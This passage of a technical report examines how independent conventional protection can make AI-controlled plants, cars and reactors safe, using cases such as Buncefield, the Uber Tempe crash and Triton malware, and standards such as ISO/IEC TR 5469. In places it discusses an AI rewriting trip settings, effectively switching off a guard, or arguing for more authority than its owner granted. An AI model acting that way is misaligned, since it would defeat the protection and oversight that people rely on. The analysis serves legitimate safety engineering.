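The Therac-25's own record was also weak evidence. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients before the first overdose. By the 3/*p* rule, that record could rule out only overdoses more frequent than about one in 170 patients. The error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. The inputs had therefore changed even though the machine had not, which violates Ladkin and Littlewood's condition for relying on past operation.

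The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 safe, and it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner describe another addition, a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single dangerous pulse, and advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software thirty years later, and that software often controlled the backups that remained. The machine's sensors also saturated, which shows that a protective system's sensors must give correct readings in the extreme states a faulty controller can create, as well as in normal operation.

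### A petrol tank with a disabled switch

The solvent tank in the earlier examples overflows if its level sensor sticks and its high-level shutdown then fails. Both things happened in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The sequence comes from the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which Britain's safety and environmental regulators published jointly in 2011:

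- **18:50 on Saturday:** petrol begins to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which can hold 6 million litres.
- **03:05 on Sunday:** the level gauge sticks while the tank continues to fill. The gauge also drives three alarms, so none of them can sound.
- **05:37:** petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spreads until it is about 360 metres across.
- **06:01:** someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump. The cloud explodes almost at once, probably because of a spark from the pump.

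The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The walls around the tanks, which should have contained the liquid, leaked at their joints, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

After the gauge stuck, the tank depended on an independent high-level switch to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Raising the switch's test lever simulated a full tank, and returning the lever to horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position intended for tanks that need a low-level warning, but on Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but the supplier had not explained this to the installer. The installer's staff did not fit the padlock, which they apparently thought was there to prevent tampering.

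The switch was independent of the gauge in the usual engineering sense, because it had its own sensor and its own way of stopping the flow. However, the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, a link listed on the last line of the non-interference checklist. The usual calculation for a device that sticks between tests assumes that each test leaves the device working. At Buncefield, the test could leave the switch disabled, and its probability of failure on demand was then close to 1 until someone raised the lever again. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds that maintenance tests showed the new switch to be working, but the operating staff had no confidence in it.

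Known outages weakened the claim just as much. Tank 912 stayed in use from the first week of April 2004 until 1 July, although people at the site knew that its previous switch was not working. Even if the switch had worked perfectly for the rest of the year, its average probability of failure on demand for 2004 would have been almost 0.25, whereas the lowest safety integrity level requires 0.1 or less.

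Meanwhile, the demands on the switch were increasing. The gauge stuck 14 times in about three months before the explosion. Supervisors used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, and sometimes let the level rise past the highest alarm. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often disabled. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge, so a threshold based on the lower flow would have been too high. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button on the supervisors' screen.

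An AI in the supervisors' place would have received the same false level from the gauge. It might have learned that a tank's level should not stay constant during a delivery, but a simple rule can detect that too. According to a paper hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could already compare expected and actual movements, though apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority describes a similar alarm as a feature of later versions of the system.

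Buncefield shows that a safety case needs evidence that the protection is in service now, as well as evidence that it passed its last test. The supplier fixed the problem by adding a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, and the pin works even if nobody understands its purpose.

### A test car with its emergency braking turned off

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The sequence of events below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

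| Seconds before impact | What the automated driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
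| 0 | Hit her at about 39 mph |

Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. At that speed, the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. Uber had also designed the system not to brake at its full permitted force if doing so could reduce the impact but not prevent it.

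The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, much like the radar-based protection that Winther and Fredriksen propose for cars. Both features turned off automatically whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

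Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and speed. In 17 of them, its braking system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at 43 to 45 mph, and Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians only up to 43 mph. But Thatcham, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the standard car might have prevented or mitigated the crash.

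Volvo's braking system also depended more on perception than a relief valve does, because it had to recognise a pedestrian from radar and camera data. It would still have provided a second chance to avoid the collision, using a system that Uber had not built.

With Volvo's braking off, the only other protection was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable. Improving the AI can therefore weaken the backup when a safety case relies on an operator.

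Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with Volvo's braking switched on. It had solved the problems of running both systems together by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. An owner who finds that an AI and its protection can't run together should therefore keep the AI off until they can, or replace the protection with something at least as capable.

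### Malware in the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts had identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to the safety system and installed malware called Triton on controllers designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have stopped it from responding when the plant was in a dangerous condition.

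Bugs in the malware prevented this. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack. The US Justice Department counts two automatic emergency shutdowns. The plant was lucky that the malware had bugs, but it was also well designed, with controllers that went to the safe state when they detected an internal fault. An owner should treat an unexplained trip as possible evidence of tampering and find its cause before restarting.

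The attack also invalidates the usual risk calculation, which multiplies the demand rate by the protection's probability of failure. That calculation is valid only if demands occur independently of whether the protection is working. An attacker who controls both the process and the protection can disable the protection first and then create the demand. Additional safety controllers don't help if the attacker can reach all of them through the same network.

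An AI with access to that network might have the same route, so at worst it could do what these attackers did. Even without malice, it might rewrite a trip setting because it had learned that trips reduce output, or an attacker might take it over and use its access. An AI that controls only a valve position through a fixed interface presents far less risk than one that can run programs on an engineer's workstation, even if both do the same job.

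Turning a physical key might have stopped the attack. According to a US government advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, the malware worked only if the controller's key switch was in its "program" position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to remove the key, store it securely and display an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode. The FBI recommends putting the safety system on an isolated network and sending any data that other systems need from it through a one-way gateway, like the one at the Purdue reactor. An AI can then learn from the safety system's data without being able to change anything in the system.

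### How protection is lost over a system's life

People may leave out or remove protection because it seems redundant. AECL saw no need for hardware that repeated the software's work, and Uber thought that a better tablet made the second operator unnecessary. An AI that performs well will make it more tempting to do the same. A shutdown system that has not acted for ten years looks like an expense, even though the AI's record gives no information about the rare failure that the shutdown system is there to stop.

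Nuisance trips can also lead staff to weaken the protection. An AI that runs the plant close to a limit will set off more alarms, and staff may respond by raising the limit or adding a delay. Uber's later experience suggests that it is better to restrict the AI to conditions in which the protection is tolerable than to restrict the protection, as Uber had done before the crash. When Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, it removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms.

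Other protection decays because nobody notices. A controller that stops working halts production, but a disabled high-level switch changes nothing until the tank is too full. Even short outages can dominate the calculation. If a shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000 when it is in service, and is out of service for 1% of the time, its average probability of failure on demand is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011,

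which is eleven times worse. Those outages add up to less than four days a year. If the AI keeps running through them, the owner has to include them in the claim, and common-cause models need a further term if outages of two channels tend to coincide.

Connections added long after the original design can also remove the protection's independence. A project to collect data for training an AI might link the safety network to the control network, and a later project might make that link two-way. Each change may be reasonable for its purpose, so the owner needs someone with the authority to reject any change that creates a path to the protection.

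There were signs of trouble in all four cases before the worst happened.

| Case | Sign that people could have acted on |
|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Canadian regulators asked AECL for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses |
| Buncefield | A supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable |
| Tempe | Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, yet rarely checked the videos |
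| Triton | A controller's key was in the "program" position, which an alarm can report |

An owner can monitor most such signs cheaply. Useful measures include how many hours each protective device is out of service, how many trips have no known cause, and how often staff bypass a device or change its settings.

### Management failures and the architecture

Defenders of independent protection can argue that these were failures of management, not of the architecture, and the investigators largely agree. The Competent Authority traced Buncefield to poor procedures, overworked staff and audits that did not check whether anyone was using the safety systems. Courts convicted five companies, including the supplier of the switch and the firm that installed it. The conventional equipment also worked where it was present. The Therac-20's circuits kept the beam off, and the safety controllers at the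 plant in the Middle East shut it down.

This is a good defence of the design, but it isn't enough to support a safety claim, which has to cover the plant as people will run it for decades, including when they forget padlocks or hire contractors. If the stated failure rate depends on good management, the safety case needs evidence of good management. Assuring the AI itself would require the same evidence, since it also depends on people keeping accurate records of training data, testing every new version and reporting failures.

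The architecture can also make safety depend less on management. The pin on the Buncefield switch requires no training, and a one-way gateway does not depend on a password. The design can go further and let the AI operate only while its protection is in service. In Uber's car, by contrast, switching on the automated driver switched off the emergency braking. On the solvent tank, the AI's commands could pass through a relay that closes only when the test lever is horizontal, the safety controller's key is in its "run" position and the shutdown loop reports no fault. Otherwise, the relay opens and the old controller takes over, or the inlet closes if there is no old controller that can manage alone. The relay could not detect a float that had stuck since its last test, so regular tests would still be necessary. But the owner would lose the AI's savings as soon as the shutdown loop went out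 of service, which gives the people who want the AI to run a reason to keep the protection working.

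## Tasks that conventional equipment cannot check or take over

The solvent tank suits independent protection because a cheap sensor can measure the danger and closing one valve removes it. In many of the jobs people most want AI to do, no cheap sensor can measure the danger and no single action removes it. Adelard's objection to conventional backups also applies to conventional monitors, because a monitor that could work out the correct output for every input could replace the AI.

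### When checking is easier than choosing

A monitor can escape this dilemma because it only has to detect outputs that could cause harm. The monitor on the solvent tank cannot work out the most economical valve opening, but it can check whether the level will stay below 300 cm. Adelard gives examples from design and planning, where conventional software can model a design that an AI produced or test a planned sequence of actions on a simulated plant. The AI can then fail most of the time, provided that the check reliably identifies the proposals that work.

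Conventional equipment can check an AI's proposals only if the owner can define the harm without defining the right answer, and if conventional sensors can measure whatever that definition refers to. The check must also finish while the harm is still avoidable, and the plant must have a safe fallback if a proposal fails the check. An AI that plans long sequences of actions across several systems rarely meets these conditions. Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the sequences such an AI might choose, let alone decide which are safe. A monitor could then detect a problem only once the plant had entered an unsafe state, which may be too late.

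Sometimes the owner can change the task so that a conventional check works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest confining an unmanned aircraft to a block of airspace, much like the German cargo drone, or running a shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it does not need AI to recognise pedestrians. This limits where the bus can go, but its owner avoids the hardest part of the safety case.

### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

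Environment and health monitors watch the AI's inputs and internal state. Adelard adds *behaviour monitors*, which keep the AI's outputs within safe limits.

An environment monitor is simple if the operational design domain consists of measurable limits, such as a range of temperatures. For an AI that interprets images, the domain might be "good lighting", and it may be infeasible to check automatically whether a picture meets that condition. The AI may also perform badly on wet surfaces if its training data contains few pictures of them, even though nobody listed them as outside the domain. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs has to learn from the same data, so a gap in the data can make both fail. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and measuring the light level.

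Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not detect every failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. It explains that a network may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on images that closely resemble its training data.

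A health monitor that measures how much a network's answer changes when its input changes slightly still depends on that network, as a confidence score does. Dario and colleagues add that engineers can learn little about the safety of the whole system from rules about the activity of individual neurons.

Conventional equipment can more often serve as a behaviour monitor. Adelard's examples include limits on a robot's range of movement and interlocks on the valves of a cooling system. But a behaviour monitor can also have the same weaknesses as the AI if its rule concerns something only a network can recognise. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor for rules such as "do not drop the object before it reaches the deposit box". The monitor compares learned representations of what the robot senses, and two situations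 with similar representations may differ in a way that matters for the rule.

### Guards that need AI to see

Bloomfield and Rushby separate perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, from action, which uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check an action against the model, for instance by calculating whether a car can stop before it reaches the vehicle ahead. But if a neural network builds the model and leaves out the vehicle, the check will pass. A monitor with a stuck level sensor would let a tank overflow for the same reason.

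Correcting the network's output helps only to the extent that its possible errors are known. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that uses data to estimate which true situations could have produced each network output. Of 54 simulated drives, 9 finished safely with the uncorrected network and all 54 did with perfect perception. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe. In the other 12, the true situation lay outside the estimated range, so the method's safety theorem, which assumes that the range contains the true situation, did not apply.

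One alternative is a guard that uses a much simpler model of its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider automatic emergency braking with a simple sensor such as radar, and think engineers could strongly assure it for a narrow purpose such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. They note that it may brake for no reason, brakes harder than an earlier response would have needed, and could cause a rear-end collision. It also covers only some hazards. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and in tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

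Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a better guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to see, and they propose several ways to depend on it less:

- **Diversity:** the guard gets its own sensors, or at least different perception software. It can also do an easier job than the main system, such as drawing a generous box around every object without deciding what the object is.
- **Layers:** an AI-based safety system sits between the main AI and the conventional emergency brake. Suppose the main AI takes an object for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment, but the middle layer could have changed lanes earlier.
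- **Narrow operating conditions:** the car carries several conventional guards, each for one situation. In dense traffic it might use radar and braking, and on an open highway it might look further ahead and control its speed.

The layered design is the most convincing because its safety claim still rests on the conventional brake. The middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to accept. But if the safety claim also depends on those stops being rare, the owner needs evidence about a neural network.

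Narrow guards raise a similar question, because something has to choose which guard is active. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to be simple, but think it may need machine learning. A selector that wrongly recognises an open highway could switch off the guard for dense traffic. Leaving all the guards on would avoid this but would cause more false alarms.

### A lidar check with a geometric guarantee

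In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how much a guard can do without AI. They reviewed four fatal crashes with published investigation reports, including the one in Tempe, and found that in each the automated system had missed or disregarded something in the car's path. They therefore limited the guard to detecting that an obstacle exists. Avoiding a collision requires the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross, but does not require identifying the obstacle as a lorry or a wall.

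The guard uses a rotating lidar with a vertical stack of laser beams. For each pair of neighbouring beams, the software calculates the slope of the line between the two points they hit. On flat road the slope is 0°, and on the back of a vehicle it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the software marks an obstacle.

If at least two beams hit an upright obstacle on level ground, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in two steps, so one of the steps must be at least 45°, well above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extend this proof to sloping ground, tilted or raised obstacles and small measurement errors. For each distance, they derive a minimum height above which the software is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. This approach first appeared in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). Nobody has derived such a limit for a neural network that detects objects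 in traffic.

A guaranteed detection distance also gives a speed limit. If the car brakes at *a*, responds after a delay *L* and has a distance *D* in which to stop, its speed must not exceed

√((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

For a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared and must detect anything at least 0.75 metres high, the speed limit is 17.71 metres per second (about 64 km/h), which corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres. The lidar could measure out to 100 metres, but beyond 21 metres or so a low obstacle might fit between the beams. More beams would raise the speed limit.

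The calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, although the guard's slowest measured computations add up to almost 0.05 seconds. Using the longer delay would lower the limit by only about 0.3 metres per second, but an assessor should check assumptions like this.

The guarantee also requires the lidar's laser light to reflect back to the sensor. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. With a range of 10 metres, the formula gives about 44 km/h. With a range of 1 metre, there is no guarantee, because the method requires the lidar to detect the road in front of the car and it cannot. Extremely reflective or transparent surfaces can also make the lidar fail.

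Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected each and concluded that 153 came from inaccurate labels and 10 from a vehicle that the software had detected in two pieces, leaving no real misses. If the observations were independent, the 3/*p* rule would support a claim of at most one miss in about 2,500. But many show the same vehicle in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

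The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a vehicle in its lane, and deleted the obstacle from the AI's output in a third of them. Below the speed limit, the guard did as well as a car that braked from the first moment, but above it the guard could not always stop the car in time.

### Letting the guard use the AI's lane detection

The guard has no lane information, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such stops by letting the guard and the AI exchange information.

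When the AI misses an obstacle, the guard can report it to the AI and request a new plan. The guard then checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. This requires no trust in the AI, because the car follows only plans that have passed the check. In a simulation with a planner that could accept such requests, the car completed 29 of 39 trips despite the missed obstacle.

The other direction is more controversial. The guard takes the positions of the lane markings from the AI and brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. For an obstacle in a neighbouring lane it releases the accelerator, and it ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues derive a rule for which AI outputs the guard may use:

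- It may use an output that neither feeds into the AI's obstacle detection nor depends on it. They place lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an output that feeds into obstacle detection, such as a cleaned-up camera image, because one fault could then mislead both the AI and the guard.
- They exclude outputs that depend on obstacle detection, such as the planned route, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

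The tests of lane sharing used a second simulator, with ten runs for each design and obstacle position. In every run, the AI behaved as if the obstacle did not exist.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
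| Synergistic Simplex, sharing lanes only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected design completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. The gain in completed routes is large, but ten runs without a collision are little evidence of safety, which depends on the geometry. The tests took place in daylight on roads without traffic, with stationary obstacles.

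### How much credit the AI still gets

Perception Simplex guarantees, without relying on the AI, that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of a certain height that the AI has missed, provided the car stays below the speed limit and the lidar can detect the obstacle. A broader claim that the car will not injure anyone would rely heavily on the AI. The guarantee would not have covered the pedestrian killed in Tempe, whose death was one of the reasons for the design, because she was walking across the road.

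The braking rule also gives the AI safety credit, because the guard acts only when the lidar detects an obstacle that is missing from the AI's own list. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes until the AI detects the deer, then hands back control even if the car goes on to hit it, because swerving into other traffic might be worse. That may be the right choice for a deer, but an AI that listed every obstacle correctly and steered into one would never trigger the brake. The AI can in effect switch off the guard by listing the obstacles it detects, much like the bypass that Wan and colleagues forbid. Braking for every obstacle in the car's path would close this gap but would cause more unnecessary stops.

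Synergistic Simplex relies more on the AI. If lane detection wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the guard only releases the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and that every such design assumes some parts work, such as the brakes. But engineers can test brakes and quantify their failure rate, which they cannot yet do for a neural network that finds lane markings.

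Bansal and colleagues' own equations show that Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex when a lane fault and a missed obstacle occur together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes an accident, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle causes one without a guard, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the guard. If both faults occur, the chance of an accident is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex. The size of the increase depends on these probabilities. Bansal and colleagues call it marginal, but with invented values of 10%, 90% and 50%, the chance rises from 10% to about 50%. Both faults might well occur together, because a single model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, and glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both. The experiments assumed correct lane detection, so they did not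 test this combination of faults, which is the only situation in which the two designs differ in safety.

An owner could still reasonably choose Synergistic Simplex, because a car that stops for every parked vehicle is of little use and may cause accidents behind it. But the safety case should include lane detection as a component that needs evidence.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A car's backup can at least brake, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its backup must do a simpler version of the AI's job for as long as necessary and then land the aircraft.

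An aircraft might use AI to find the runway in camera images. If a monitor rejects the AI's result early enough, a conventional autopilot can climb away and circle. But if the runway has no radio landing aid, this only postpones the problem, because no conventional equipment on board can find the runway. The owner would have to keep enough fuel in reserve to reach an airport that has a radio landing aid, and prohibit use of the AI where no such airport is within range. Safety would then rest on conventional equipment again, but it would depend on the flight plan as well as the monitor.

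The problem also arises with cars and nuclear reactors. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is safe only if the drivers behind notice in time. Bloomfield and Rushby, referring to Fukushima, point out that even a complete reactor shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

### Handing over to a person

Without a conventional backup, the AI usually has to hand control to a person. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that this handover is a major hazard, and that nuclear plants should not adopt high levels of automation until they can show that the risk of this handover is acceptable. They cite a 2010 incident, not involving AI, at the American plant Arkansas Nuclear One. The transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was incomplete, and the reactor's power rose too high within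 about 40 seconds.

Their list of ways a transfer can go wrong includes failures by both the machine and the person. The machine may check for the wrong warning signs, request help too late, or stop monitoring before the person has fully taken over. The person may not respond, may take over without understanding the state of the plant, or may insist on control during a phase that only the machine can handle.

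Long inactivity makes most of these failures more likely. Bye worried that people who only watch will lose the skill to step in, and the operator in Tempe had stopped watching. Adelard adds that operators need to be able to do the task themselves to judge the AI's work, yet one motive for buying AI may be to employ less skilled staff. Daily handovers give the operator practice but create hundreds of chances to fail each year. If the AI hands over only once in five years, there are few such chances, but the operator may never have taken over before and will probably face a situation too difficult for the AI.

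A person can be the backup only if there is enough time to notice that something is wrong, find out what, choose a response and carry it out. Five minutes might be enough on the slow solvent tank if a clear alarm sounds, but a few seconds in a car will not be. If a conventional controller can keep the machine safe for even ten or twenty minutes, the owner can let it take over first and the person afterwards, so that the safety claim for the first minutes does not depend on anyone's attention.

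### Advice that passes through an operator

An AI adviser that can discuss anything may be harder to contain than an AI that controls one valve, even though a person decides whether to follow its advice. Operators can do things that no one would let an AI do directly, such as bypassing an interlock, resetting a trip, postponing a test or sending a colleague into a vessel. Bad advice on any of these can cause harm that the shutdown logic cannot prevent, either because the operator has disabled it or because it does not cover that hazard. The shutdown loop still protects against some other bad advice. If a language model suggests opening the inlet too far and the operator agrees, the loop will close the shut-off valve at 280 cm.

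The operator then has to monitor the AI, and Adelard describes how this can fail. Operators may overestimate what the AI has taken into account, or trust it on hard cases because it did well on easy ones. They may keep trusting it after the plant has changed and its advice has got worse. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong. Asking the AI for explanations is of limited help, since Adelard thinks current methods do not give correct and meaningful reasons for a network's output.

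A correct diagnosis can make bad advice more persuasive. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor that is losing its cooling. A language model may identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. A model with an incomplete diagnosis may still give good advice, such as telling the operator to wait, check a reading or call someone with more authority.

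Their framework therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It checks whether the evidence is valid, whether the model's account of the hazard is correct, whether procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action, and what a simulation predicts will happen. An action that fails any of these checks is ineligible, even if it does well on the others. The plant's owner sets the level of authority, and the model cannot raise it, even if its output includes reasons why the situation requires more.

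Like the monitor on the tank, this tool relies on the fact that checking a proposed action is easier than finding the best one. But it has the same limits as any written rules and simulations, and Misra and colleagues present it as a research tool that does not establish whether operators will use the advice well. It has profiles for only two kinds of plant, a stirred reactor and a distillation column.

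An owner can also limit what an operator can do based only on the AI's advice. Bypassing a trip could require a physical key and the agreement of a second person who has read the instruments but not the AI's summary of them.

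## What standards and regulators accept

An owner who has put independent protection around an AI must still persuade an inspector or certifier that the AI doesn't need certification. As of late 2026, the main official documents on AI and safety accept this arrangement in principle, but they differ on how completely the protection must separate the AI from the potential harm. Several are non-binding advice.

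### Control and protection in the general standards

IEC 61508 distinguishes between running a plant, which it calls the *equipment under control*, and protecting it. A *safety-related system* is one designated to perform safety functions with sufficient reliability. The owner may choose not to classify the control system as safety-related if it is separate from the protective system and independent of it. The owner must also allow for every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure of the control system. IEC 61511 applies the same separation to process plants, with the limits on credit used in the earlier calculations.

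This scheme does not depend on how the control system works, so an AI can replace a conventional controller if it stays on the control side. Its dangerous failures are fairly easy to foresee when it commands one valve, which can only be too far open, too far closed, stuck or constantly moving. They are much harder to foresee when the AI coordinates fifty valves and particular combinations are dangerous.

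Established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels by how close they come to a safety function. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to the solvent tank.

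| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions | A neural network decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no decisions | An AI looks for faults in the shutdown loop's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | An AI writes part of the shutdown loop's software |
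| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI controls the inlet valve, and so affects how often the level reaches 280 cm |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | An AI prepares invoices in a walled-off part of the same computer |

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with those standards plus additional methods, but neither approach is enough for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, even if the software library they run on is in Class I.

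At Level D, the ordinary rules for reducing risk are enough for every technology class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At the other levels, the AI may learn only before it goes into service, and ISO and IEC knew of no methods that would make Class III technology safe enough.

Whether an uncertified AI can run a plant therefore depends largely on whether its use is classed as Level C or Level D. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which describes almost any AI controller. On a strict reading, TR 5469 offers no way to let a Class III network control the solvent tank, however good the shutdown loop is. Winther and Fredriksen, by contrast, would let such a network keep learning while it ran the plant.

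An owner who adds the latch that permanently disconnects the AI after one trip could argue for Level D. TR 5469 requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" for that level, and the latch would limit the AI to adding one demand in the plant's lifetime. An assessor might reply that one demand is still an effect. But TR 5469 presents its classification as an example, not a rule, so the owner could still make the argument.

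TR 5469 supports the approach more clearly on design. It recommends an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI alone, and lists three options: a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts the AI's actions, and several learned models with a voter. It says that one of these may be sufficient. The voter is the weakest of these options. TR 5469 suggests that separately trained models are unlikely to fail on the same cases, but the experiments on separately written programs give little reason to expect this. It also suggests that simulation could demonstrate the absence of common-cause failures between networks. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because ruling out rare joint failures would take an impractical number of tests.

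ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Progress is slow. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a project page of the Serbian standards body ISS, lists the part with worked examples as a committee draft on which voting closed in April 2026.

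### The nuclear regulators' joint paper

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the joint view of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI does not commit the others.

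The three regulators know of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. That makes it hard to trust such a component with any function that must be reliable, so the reliability may have to come from the system's architecture. If conventional systems limit what goes into the AI and what comes out, people can trust the wider system "rather than the AI component itself". Where an AI acts before anyone could check its output and its failure could seriously affect safety, the regulators think either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures.

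They also expect a nuclear plant to have several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends wholly on one. The basic arrangement on the solvent tank would not be enough there. An AI that gets no safety credit does not count as a layer, so the tank's single shutdown loop would be its only one.

In one of their examples, an AI with no connection to any controls studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, so the reactor's protection has to trip the reactor more often. The regulators regard it as a key safety principle that nothing should put undue stress on reactor protection, so for them an AI's effect on the demand rate is a safety matter even if the protection works every time.

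The paper also questions whether the AI is needed. Engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology because engineers can analyse how it fails, and British law backs that preference. Adding an AI may complicate a system that was straightforward without it.

### Three justifications and the ALARP test

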